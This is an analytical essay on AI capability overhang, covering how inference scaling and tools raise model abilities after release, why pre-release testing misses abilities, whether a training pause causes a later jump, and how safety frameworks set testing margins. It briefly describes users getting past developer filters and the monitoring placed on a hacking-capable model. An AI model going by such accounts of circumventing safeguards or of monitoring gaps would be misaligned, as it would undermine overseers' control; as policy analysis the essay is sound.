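Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the method to newer models. It estimated that OpenAI's o1 had about a ninefold gain over GPT-4o on a test of PhD-level science. Early reasoning models showed gains of around tenfold, though estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100. Training the models to reason and letting them think for longer contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would mean a factor of about three from each. Only the longer thinking is a gain that a finished model can make, since training a model to reason is now a standard part of making one.

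More recent data allow a similar estimate for inference alone. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared the best models at different levels of training compute. To score 70% on the same kind of science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. A roughly 14-fold increase in inference therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. (The post gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is closer to 1.2.) This ratio varies by task and holds only while extra tokens still help.

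### Three ways that testing before release fails

Developers' safety rules mostly concern the model itself. A developer tests the model, adds safeguards to match the results, and releases it. Goemans and colleagues identify three problems that can weaken this approach.

In an elicitation failure, testers miss an ability the model has. The laboratory at the start of this section missed one because it used too few tokens and the wrong tools. It could run more tests, but it can't try every setup users will invent over the following year. The paper focuses on this problem and argues that testing before release alone may become structurally inefficient.

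In a mitigation failure, testers find the ability but the developer can't prevent its misuse. Users may get past the developer's filters, or avoid them by switching to a model that anyone can download and using more inference to make up for its weaknesses. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, a downloadable model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

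The third problem is overhang cost, the expected harm from missing an ability. It can rise even as testing improves. Suppose a laboratory halves its chance of missing a dangerous ability, from 10% to 5%, but a missed ability in its next model would do four times as much harm. The expected harm doubles. More capable models can do more damage, and cheaper inference lets more people discover what the testers overlooked.

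### How far the base model limits the gains

Goemans and colleagues propose new test standards, monitoring and forecasting, but they would keep testing models before release. They also consider the objection that improvements outside the model change little because the base model still limits what they can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known agents used models at or near the frontier, which supports this objection.

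Good evidence supports this objection. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget, and that extra tokens eventually stopped helping in every period examined. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) tests how well models come up with scientific ideas. In its tests, tools raised the average score of the strongest quarter of models by 0.76 but lowered the weakest quarter's average by 0.18.

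Qian and colleagues found the opposite: the weaker of their two models gained more. This is probably because a stronger model had already turned much of the reasoning into code, whereas in *AgentIdeaBench* each model had to use the tools well itself. A weak model can therefore gain a lot from a setup designed by a more capable model or person.

There is also a theoretical reason to think that a setup can add something the model lacks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves, given an assumption from complexity theory, that a program which organises a search can solve problems that a model allowed only a short chain of reasoning cannot. The paper also describes attempts to train models to work without the surrounding program. Models of the same size never matched the original model and its program together, though larger ones could narrow or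 close the gap.

Goemans and colleagues reply that more people will be able to do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the most capable systems still need the best base models. They want other safeguards to complement model tests, not replace them. Their argument is a fair answer on misuse, but it largely accepts the objection's point about the most capable systems.

For a laboratory deciding how to protect its best model, it is more useful to know how far the model could exceed its test results. Nobody has found that limit on AISI's hacking tasks. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on these tasks were still improving when the tests stopped at 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that the latest models score higher still with more than 100 million.

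## Whether a pause causes a later jump, and what that shows about inevitability

If governments banned large training runs, existing models would still gain abilities as users built better tools around them and tokens got cheaper. Critics of such a ban argue that the stock of chips would also keep growing, so the first run after the ban could be far larger than any before and cause a jump in capabilities, even though the pause was meant to give people time to prepare.

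### The argument for not stopping

Suppose governments agree that for three years nobody may exceed the largest training run so far. Factories keep making chips, designers keep improving them, and researchers keep testing methods on small models. When the agreement ends, a laboratory can put three years of hardware growth into one run. Without the agreement, it would have trained several models in between, and its staff would have found faults in each and corrected some before starting the next. Instead, they go straight from a model they know well to one that is generations ahead.

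The argument is that a pause makes the last stretch before dangerous abilities go by faster, and that safety work done in that stretch is worth more than earlier work because people learn most about dangerous models from models that are nearly as capable. It can hold even if AI ends up no further along than it would have been without the pause.

OpenAI used a version of this argument in 2023. The forum post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces a passage in which the company wrote that many of its people thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and for the takeoff, the climb from AGI to something far more capable, to be slow. OpenAI thought an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". Another post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, argues that the overhang is plausibly smaller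 now than it will be later, and that a new computing technology, a rush of capital or a moratorium on large training runs could suddenly enlarge it.

OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* treats slowing down as a question of timing. It calls a permanent halt neither possible nor desirable, but says that slowing down at critical moments will probably be important, and that the most advanced projects may at some point need to limit the growth of compute for new models.

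Readers of the forum post found two weaknesses in the argument. First, if AGI arrives soon, companies will still be able to enlarge their training runs a great deal, which is a large overhang by most definitions. The argument therefore works only if waiting would make the overhang even larger. Second, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which seems inconsistent with worrying about too much compute. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, though a company's interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false.

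OpenAI has since moved further towards expecting gradual progress. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company now regards its decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as "outsized caution" that came from expecting a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this, arguing that the staged release of GPT-2 already followed the gradual approach.

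Also in 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose used the argument against a pause. Most proposals for a pause covered training but not the development of chips, whose performance per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, hardware would make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty, and lifting the ban would release the whole gain at once. Belrose conceded that governments could lift it in stages but doubted they would manage to, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and those inside would face pressure to end it quickly.

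Belrose also argued that safety research would suffer during the pause itself. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI to study, and Belrose thinks much of their theoretical work from those years has aged badly. A pause would again leave them without new models to test their ideas on.

### Two ways to resume

Zach Stein-Perlman argues in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that a cap on training compute leads to faster progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and only if progress can then return most of the way to where it would have been without the cap.

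For the second condition, Stein-Perlman compared two simplified models. In one, growth resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays everything by three years without causing a jump. In the other, an underlying trend continues during the pause, and laboratories catch up to it as soon as they are allowed to. Stein-Perlman expected the truth to lie between the two but didn't know where.

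The hardware part of the question is easier to quantify. Suppose a three-year pause begins when the largest run already uses all the available compute, so the overhang is zero. The earlier formula then depends only on how much the available compute grows in three years.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Growth in three years | Overhang in orders of magnitude | Equivalent in normal growth of training runs |
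|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, with budgets fixed | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 0.4 | 8 months |
| Available compute, at the recent growth rate of chip sales | 2.5 times | 16 times | 1.2 | 20 months |
| Available compute, at the growth rate of a leading laboratory | 4 times | 64 times | 1.8 | 31 months |

The last column assumes that the largest runs normally grow fivefold a year. In the top row, the pause creates a reserve smaller than one ordinary year's growth. In the bottom row, the first run after the pause could be 64 times as large as the last run before it. That is still less than the 125-fold increase that three years of normal growth would have produced without a pause. Most of the difference between the rows comes from whether companies would keep buying more chips during a pause.

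Better algorithms could add to the reserve. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year during a three-year pause, effective compute would gain another factor of 27, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. A reader commenting on a forum post about overhang estimated that the first run after such a pause could be about 32,000 times larger in effective compute, multiplying 64 for better chips by 64 for better algorithms and 8 for bigger budgets. But chips would have to improve fourfold every year to give a factor of 64. At 1.4 times a year, they would give 2.7, and the total would fall to about 1,400. If budgets for the largest run didn't grow either, it would fall to about 175.

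Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, worked out a case between Stein-Perlman's two models. In this scenario a laboratory's compute doubles every six months. The speed of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, and more capable models make research faster. Without a pause, the laboratory needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. If it pauses for d months, starting in month z, then a later milestone that was due in month t₀ arrives in month t, where:

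2^(t/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

The last term is the research that the laboratory missed during the pause and must still do afterwards. Suppose the pause lasts for the first 12 months. The final milestone was due in month 18, so the right-hand side is 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, which puts the milestone in month 23. The 12-month pause delays the milestone by about five months. The laboratory has four times as much compute when it resumes, so it makes 18 months' worth of progress in a little over 11 months.

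If the laboratory instead pauses for a year starting in month 12, it finishes in month 27, about nine months late, but it makes the last six months' worth of progress in just over three months. In both cases, it progresses faster than normal after the pause but never gets back to the old schedule, because it always misses some research during the pause. The numbers are assumptions, but they show how a laboratory could speed up a lot after a pause without fully catching up.

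### What holds a laboratory back

Gan's hypothetical laboratory can use its new compute efficiently from the first day, but a real one might waste much of it. A training run 64 times as large as any its staff had attempted would probably hit hardware, software and data failures that smaller runs never revealed. Stein-Perlman thought that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, but couldn't say how much better.

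A cautious laboratory would therefore enlarge its runs in stages. If each run is at most five times the size of the last and takes six months, including preparation and testing, the laboratory needs three runs, or 18 months, to use up a 64-fold reserve. The same increase would normally take 31 months. That is a serious acceleration, but safety staff would still get two intermediate models to study. A laboratory that feared a rival might skip the stages, accept the waste and hope that the model was good enough.

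A pause would also slow the research that makes large training runs worthwhile. Some methods help large models much more than small ones, so researchers limited to small models could easily discard those methods. AI companies use their best models to write code and run experiments, so without better models their research speeds up less. New models also bring in revenue, user data, and ambitious recruits who might otherwise choose another field. Stein-Perlman concluded from these feedback loops that a full return to the old trend was even less realistic than it first appeared.

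A cap on compute could, however, speed up progress in algorithms. When laboratories expect twice as many chips next year, their researchers look for ways to use them. A cap would give researchers a stronger reason to look for methods that need far less compute, and those methods might also work at full scale after the cap ends. Stein-Perlman doubted this because laboratories already have strong reasons to look for such methods. Neither side has produced much evidence, although the possible gain from algorithms is about as large as the hardware reserve.

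Chipmakers build for the sales they expect. If a pause convinced investors that much larger models would not come for years, they would pay for fewer data centres and less chip research, and the reserve would grow more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on how many chips people buy for purposes other than training the next model.

### The search for precedents

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for the same pattern in other technologies. To qualify, a technology had to stop progressing for an outside reason, such as a law or a war, while some important input kept improving. Progress then had to be faster than before until it returned to the old trend. Heninger checked several hundred graphs from 21 case studies and a database of 135 entries, and also considered products that governments had banned and later allowed.

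Land speed records came closest to showing a jump after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime engineers had developed the jet engine for aircraft, though private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years. It never quite reached the pre-war trend, and then progress stopped again. Few people spent much money on such cars, so Heninger suspected that in a more important field somebody would have adopted the new technology sooner, which would have made progress smoother.

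Readers suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example, when the great powers agreed by treaty to limit their battleships. The agreement lapsed in 1936, and the United States Navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Aircraft had improved greatly while the treaty was in force, so the new aircraft carriers were also far more powerful than the old ones. When Heninger checked the figures, the American navy and perhaps the Italian seemed to have caught up, but no other great power's navy had. A naval historian then persuaded Heninger that the data were unreliable, with errors of up to a factor of ten. The war is also enough to explain the growth, since the United States would have built many ships to fight Japan with or without an earlier treaty.

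Other candidates failed for different reasons. Progress in optical cables stalled and then jumped back to the trend, but the cause was technical, since the next generation of cable needed three separate improvements before it would work. Prohibition stopped legal alcohol production in the United States from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general advanced. Heninger found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Nuclear power is still heavily regulated, and its supporters hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold. If they expected a full return to the 1960s trend, they would predict a millionfold cut.

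Heninger thought bans rarely end the way the argument requires. The coalition that passed a ban usually still exists when the ban comes up for renewal, and governments often replace a ban with permanent rules. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and resumed them the next year under strict guidelines. Heninger concluded that an overhang after a pause is plausible but should not be the default expectation.

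A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that progress in most technologies depends mainly on research into them, whereas the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which will get cheaper whether or not laboratories train new models. The land speed record supports this objection. Jet engines improved because airlines and air forces wanted them, and the record jumped once drivers could get one.

The search found few clean cases of a ban being fully lifted, so it is better evidence about how bans end than about what happens after a full lifting. Its standard was also strict. A laboratory that recovered only half of its lost progress in a few months would not count as a full match, but its safety staff would still have a serious problem.

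### Three different conclusions

People who cite the overhang may mean that a pause would do harm, that it would help less than its supporters expect, or that nobody should attempt one, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Critics who argue that a pause would be harmful must show that the jump afterwards does more harm than the delay does good. That depends more on the speed of the jump than on its size. Suppose the last stretch before dangerous AI would normally take two years, but a laboratory gets through it in 18 months after a three-year pause. Safety researchers lose six months of work on nearly dangerous models and gain 36 months of work on weaker ones, so they come out behind only if a month of the late work is worth more than six months of the early work. If the laboratory gets through the last stretch in three months, they lose 21 months, and they come out behind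 if a month of the late work is worth more than about 1.7 months of the early work.

Gan's model gives another test. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and divides the danger into two parts. One part comes from having a model of a given ability in the world, and grows with each month spent at that level. The other comes from moving to a more capable model, and depends on how far ability rises. Even if safety researchers learn nothing during a 12-month pause, pausing at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the laboratory waits with a fairly harmless model and afterwards spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. Under the same assumption, a pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory spends it with a dangerous model.

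Gan acknowledges that this result depends on a generous assumption, that the danger per month rises in proportion to speed. Moving twice as fast then doubles the danger per month but halves the number of months, so speed alone adds no danger. If the danger per month instead rose with the square of the speed, covering the same ground twice as fast would double this part of the danger. Critics of a pause fear something like this. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, has warned that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

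In the model, risk depends much more on what researchers do during the pause than on hardware growth. When the laboratory moves its idle research compute into safety work, and that work succeeds to some degree, the risk falls by 21 to 68 points, depending on the assumptions about how safety research works. Belrose's doubt about safety research without new models is therefore a stronger objection to a pause than hardware growth.

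The claim that a pause helps less than it seems is easier to defend. In the bottom row of the earlier table, a laboratory that could use all its compute at once would recover 31 of the 36 months lost to the pause, so later models would arrive only about five months behind schedule. But governments would still have had three years to pass laws, secure laboratories and train inspectors. If AGI would otherwise have arrived during those years, they could have done this work before AGI instead of after it.

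Whether anyone should attempt a pause depends on more than overhang. Belrose also predicted that a pause would lead to illegal laboratories, careless researchers moving to countries with looser rules, and hostility between countries inside and outside the pause. These could be good reasons against a pause even if the overhang argument is wrong.

### From a reserve to an inevitable outcome

The existence of a reserve does not by itself prove that nobody can prevent what comes next, because that conclusion needs at least six premises. Some people treat it as proof anyway.

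| Premise | Does it depend on choices about chips, spending or release? |
|---|---|
| 1. Some developer could soon train a much larger model. | Only on past choices, which nobody can now change |
| 2. The reserve will last or keep growing. | Yes, on chip production and spending |
| 3. Somebody will use most of it in one step. | Yes, on how fast developers enlarge their runs and how any cap ends |
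| 4. The resulting model will have dangerous abilities. | Partly; it also depends on how ability grows with compute |
| 5. The safeguards will not be ready. | Yes, on when developers start preparing and whether they wait before release |
| 6. Nobody can change the choices behind premises 2, 3 and 5 in time. | Yes, on whether companies and governments can cooperate |

Premise 1 is true of some developers today, and it is the only premise that the existence of a reserve establishes. If the other five each had a 90% chance of being true and were independent, the conclusion would have a 59% chance. They are not independent, since a race between countries would make several of them more likely together. Still, a 59% chance would be alarming but far from certain.

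The argument depends most on its last premise. People who believe it are usually picturing a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by racing whatever the other does. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) questions this picture with a hypothetical example. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order led by you. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10%, and the world order is somewhere between one led by you and one led by your rival.

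A government might value the order it would lead at 100 and extinction at 0. If its rival is rushing, winning the race is worth 50 and losing it is worth at most 40, so the government does better to rush too. If its rival is holding back, rushing is still worth 50, but holding back is worth 90% of the value the government places on a shared order. In that case, it does better to hold back if it values the shared order at more than about 56. A government that values a rival-led order at 20 might value a shared one at 60, and would do better to hold back. A government that thinks a rival-led order is no better than extinction might value a shared one at 50, and would rush.

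If two sides each prefer to hold back as long as the other does, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Expectations can then decide the outcome. If each government assumes that the other will race, both race, and each takes the result as proof that it was right. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, points out that claiming that a race is inevitable can therefore help cause one, but also admits that real governments may race regardless because they misjudge the risks or care about other things.

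Growing compute makes cooperation harder to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines two countries that pause with one six months behind the other. If the country behind secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more compute. The leader has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on, so it must pay for closer monitoring. With Gan's invented costs and benefits, the agreement is worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

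Algorithms make this worse because inspectors can count chips but can't easily see a research team improving its methods. Carlsmith notes that any compute outside the agreement becomes more powerful as those methods improve. But *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that critics dismiss verification too quickly, when countries could use chips that reveal their location, physical inspections, or matched cuts in compute. Matched cuts would also slow Gan's clock, which depends on the growth of compute. Premise 6 is therefore a serious possibility that gets more likely the longer chips accumulate, but it depends on decisions that governments have not yet made.

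### Change that would come anyway

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick claimed that large social change is now inevitable even if AI development stops. His claim is about the adoption gap. Companies have barely begun to reorganise around existing models, and they could keep reorganising for years without a new model. Reed, summarising a podcast interview on slowing AI, calls the same gap a "product overhang".

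Mollick's claim is much easier to believe than the claim that a dangerous model is inevitable, because the models already exist and nobody can withdraw the ones people have downloaded. A large change may be coming, but its form isn't settled, since governments, employers and schools could still affect who gains from the models, how fast jobs change and which uses stay illegal.

The claim supports neither side of the pause debate by itself. It could be used to argue that a pause is pointless because society will be transformed anyway. In the interview that Reed summarises, the gap is instead a reason not to fear a pause, since the economy could keep growing for years as people learned to use existing models. Changes to office work in the meantime also matter little if the aim of a pause is to prevent a model that can break into well-defended networks on its own.

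### The critics' best reply

The adoption gap does support the case against a pause in another way. Heninger doubted that hardware would keep improving during a pause, because AI companies are the main buyers of AI chips and would have less use for them. That was reasonable when most of the excitement was about the next model. By 2026, customers wanted more output from existing models than providers could comfortably supply, and OpenAI was using about half of its compute to serve them. If customers kept finding new uses for those models, their payments would keep financing data centres throughout the pause. As soon as it ended, companies could move many of the chips in those data centres to training.

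Training would then be like the land speed record, with a large separate market improving its most important input. Even a partial return to the old trend would be enough to support the critics' argument that this is dangerous. In the bottom row of the table, a laboratory that could use only a quarter of the reserve would still have enough for a run 16 times as large as its last.

Critics can also argue that a pause would tend to end at a bad moment. Stein-Perlman lists several ways a cap could end suddenly, including a court ruling, a change of mind in government, and a "Sputnik moment", when a rival's success frightens a country into competing. A laboratory that resumed during such a scare would have little patience for training in stages. Governments that foresaw the jump might keep extending the pause to avoid it, but each extension would enlarge the reserve.

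The overhang argument is strong against capping training for years, letting chips accumulate, and then removing the cap all at once, but it is much weaker against other ways of slowing AI. Stein-Perlman called it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI in general creates an overhang, since measures that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas don't necessarily leave a larger stock of chips. Even a cap on training doesn't have to end in a jump if governments raise it gradually.

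## How safety margins, retesting and forecasts allow for overhang

A laboratory can prepare for a jump in capability without slowing its research if it starts while its models are still well short of dangerous. It first sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to break into well-defended networks without help. The laboratory also sets a lower alert level and tests its models regularly. When a model reaches the alert level, the staff begin work on the safeguards. If the alert level is low enough, they finish before any model reaches the threshold.

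### How wide the margin has to be

The safety margin is the distance between the alert and the threshold. When measured in effective compute, it is a ratio. With a margin of ten, the staff start preparing when their model has a tenth of the effective compute at which they expect the dangerous ability to appear.

Growth uses up the margin in two stages. At worst, a model falls just short of the alert in one test, and the laboratory doesn't find out that its models have passed it until the next. If tests are a factor r apart in effective compute, its models may by then be almost r times past the alert. The staff then need L years to prepare, while effective compute grows by a factor g a year, which adds a factor of g^L. The margin therefore has to be at least:

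margin = r × g^L

Suppose the laboratory tests after every fourfold increase and needs nine months to prepare. Its compute quadruples each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so g is 12:

4 × 12^0.75 = 4 × 6.4 = about 26

If software improved tenfold a year instead, which is Epoch AI's best guess for software progress of all kinds, g would be 40:

4 × 40^0.75 = 4 × 15.9 = about 64

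If a laboratory kept the 26-fold margin while growing fortyfold a year, a late alert could come only six months before it reached the threshold, and its safeguards would be ready three months too late.

| Change to the first example | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| The laboratory tests after every doubling | 13 |
| Preparation takes three months | 7 |
| Effective compute grows fortyfold a year | 64 |
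| Users' tools add a fivefold gain that the tests missed | 130 |
| The laboratory can enlarge its biggest run twentyfold while it prepares | 180 |
| The laboratory stops enlarging its models when the alert goes off | 4 |

Latent ability and hardware overhang both require a much larger safety margin than ordinary growth does. In the row with the twentyfold increase, the laboratory has a hardware overhang of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Its compute would normally grow only 2.8-fold in nine months, so a margin based on that trend would be much too small.

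The last row assumes that the laboratory tests models partway through long training runs. If it tests only finished models, and its next run is twenty times the size of the last, then r is 20 and the laboratory needs a twentyfold margin even if it has promised to stop.

Compute is an imperfect measure of ability, so these numbers are rougher than they look. Nobody knows how much effective compute a model needs to break into a well-defended network until some model does it. Reinforcement learning aimed at hacking could greatly improve that ability while adding little to the model's total effective compute. Researchers also have to estimate how much better algorithms contribute, and that contribution may be ten times greater in a full-sized run than in a small experiment. A laboratory could instead base the alert on an easier version of the dangerous task, such as breaking into a poorly defended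 network, but it would still have to guess how long its models would take to get from the easy version to the hard one.

### The early rules

Companies first wrote their rules in terms of effective compute and time. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Its safety margin was a sixfold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

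The South Korean internet company Naver planned to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this rule at 90% but called for detail on which tasks counted as performance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies' policies covered how often to test, while twelve covered accountability.

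Anthropic's sixfold safety margin could leave it very little time to prepare. Because it tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a late alert could leave a factor of only 1.5 before the threshold, which is two months of growth at a twelvefold annual rate. That was acceptable only because Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Google DeepMind made a weaker promise, to put further deployment or development on hold or take additional measures such as more precise tests.

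A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept its rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic ways of bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

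Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval from three months to six so that testers would not rush. This was reasonable if better tests found more latent ability than three extra months of progress could add, but the company published no figures that would show whether they did.

### What the companies promise in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not tie testing to a multiple of compute or set a numerical margin. It took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that an internal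 model poses significantly greater risks. In both cases, Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant.

These extra analyses cover new models and models used inside the company. If customers find a much better way to use an old model, Anthropic does not have to report on it until the next Risk Report, up to six months later. The old six-month rule allowed a similar delay, but it explicitly treated accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation as a reason to test again.

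Dropping the promise to pause was a bigger change. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It can still choose to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, said honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company won't keep, but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

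Both reactions are fair, but the margin formula shows a further problem. A laboratory that promises to stop needs a margin of only r, while one that may keep going needs r × g^L. Anthropic dropped the promise and the number in successive versions of the policy, even though dropping the promise made a good estimate of the margin more important.

Anthropic has since held models back anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up. A pause in releases protects the public from those models, but does not by itself stop the models inside a company from improving.

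Anthropic's policy includes one threshold for speed. AI research counts as dramatically accelerated if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and automation is a plausible cause. According to a footnote, if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate means growth of about 81-fold. If models are tested at each fourfold increase in effective compute and preparation takes nine months, the necessary safety margin would rise from about 21-fold to 108-fold. To keep the old margin, staff would have to prepare in half the time. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the problem is no longer hypothetical.

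On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this on its forecasts for later models and its general pace of improvement, not on anything its current models had done. A day earlier, the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible, and acting on the forecast is the more cautious choice.

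The warning may still have come late. A few days before, METR had reported in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. If METR is right, months passed between the alert and the company's recognition of it. The formula assumes everybody agrees on a test result at once, so a laboratory should add to L any time it spends arguing about the result.

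*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common threshold for the speed of progress. A company crosses it if its models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline rate, measured between models at least three months apart. Companies that release more often compare their newest model with an older one. The three-month minimum keeps a single quick release from triggering an alert, but waiting for a fivefold speed-up makes the alert very late. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and the baseline is ninefold growth a year, effective compute would have grown about 16-fold during those three months. At that pace, a laboratory that tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute and then needed nine months to prepare would need a safety margin of about 15,000-fold.

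The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the idea of a safety margin but no longer gives numbers for when to test. Google sets alert thresholds to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. It may test more often or move the thresholds "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The definition of an alert threshold covers capability growth between tests but doesn't mention growth while Google prepares safeguards, so an alert could meet the definition and still leave too little time to build them.

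Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It reassesses a later version only if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. When a model reaches an alert, staff examine it more closely and write a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but it can change the alert if the model proves far from dangerous. Google also added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, with measures in proportion to the smaller risk.

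The framework allows for gains after release by having testers use the tools and inference compute that other people are likely to add. Attackers may work much harder than Google's testers to bring out a model's hacking ability, so tests of that ability need to be conservative. For machine learning research, by contrast, Google expects that nobody outside the company will try significantly harder than its own staff, and it can observe how much the model speeds up those staff.

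The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no numerical margin either, although the 2023 draft called for tests whenever effective compute doubled. It has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, and OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficient safeguards. The gap between the levels gives some warning before a model reaches Critical. But OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do when a model reached Critical, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out.

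It had to work that out in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones. It also required monitoring whenever Astra was used with tools, and moved research into better-isolated systems, which delayed many experiments. The monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Part of this work had begun after a separate security incident involving Hugging Face.

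By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* could confirm that the model was at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is very close to the danger the imaginary laboratory feared. OpenAI's margin was too small to prepare at full speed, so it slowed down, which reduces g^L. Improvising probably set the company back more than preparing earlier would have.

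OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in late September that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A check at that point could catch a dangerous ability before the largest increase in compute, which testing a finished model cannot do.

### Margins in law

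The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to society, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers of these models can comply with the Act.

Signatories to the Code must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and users who get around safeguards. It covers more than the formula's margin, but the Code doesn't say how large it should be, so each company decides how much is enough.

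Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, inference compute, the stage of development or who has access. Signatories also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and monitor models after release.

The Code also requires forecasts. Signatories divide each risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The estimates may be poor at first, but regulators can later compare them with what happened. A company whose models repeatedly reached tiers sooner than it forecast would then have good reason to widen its safety margin.

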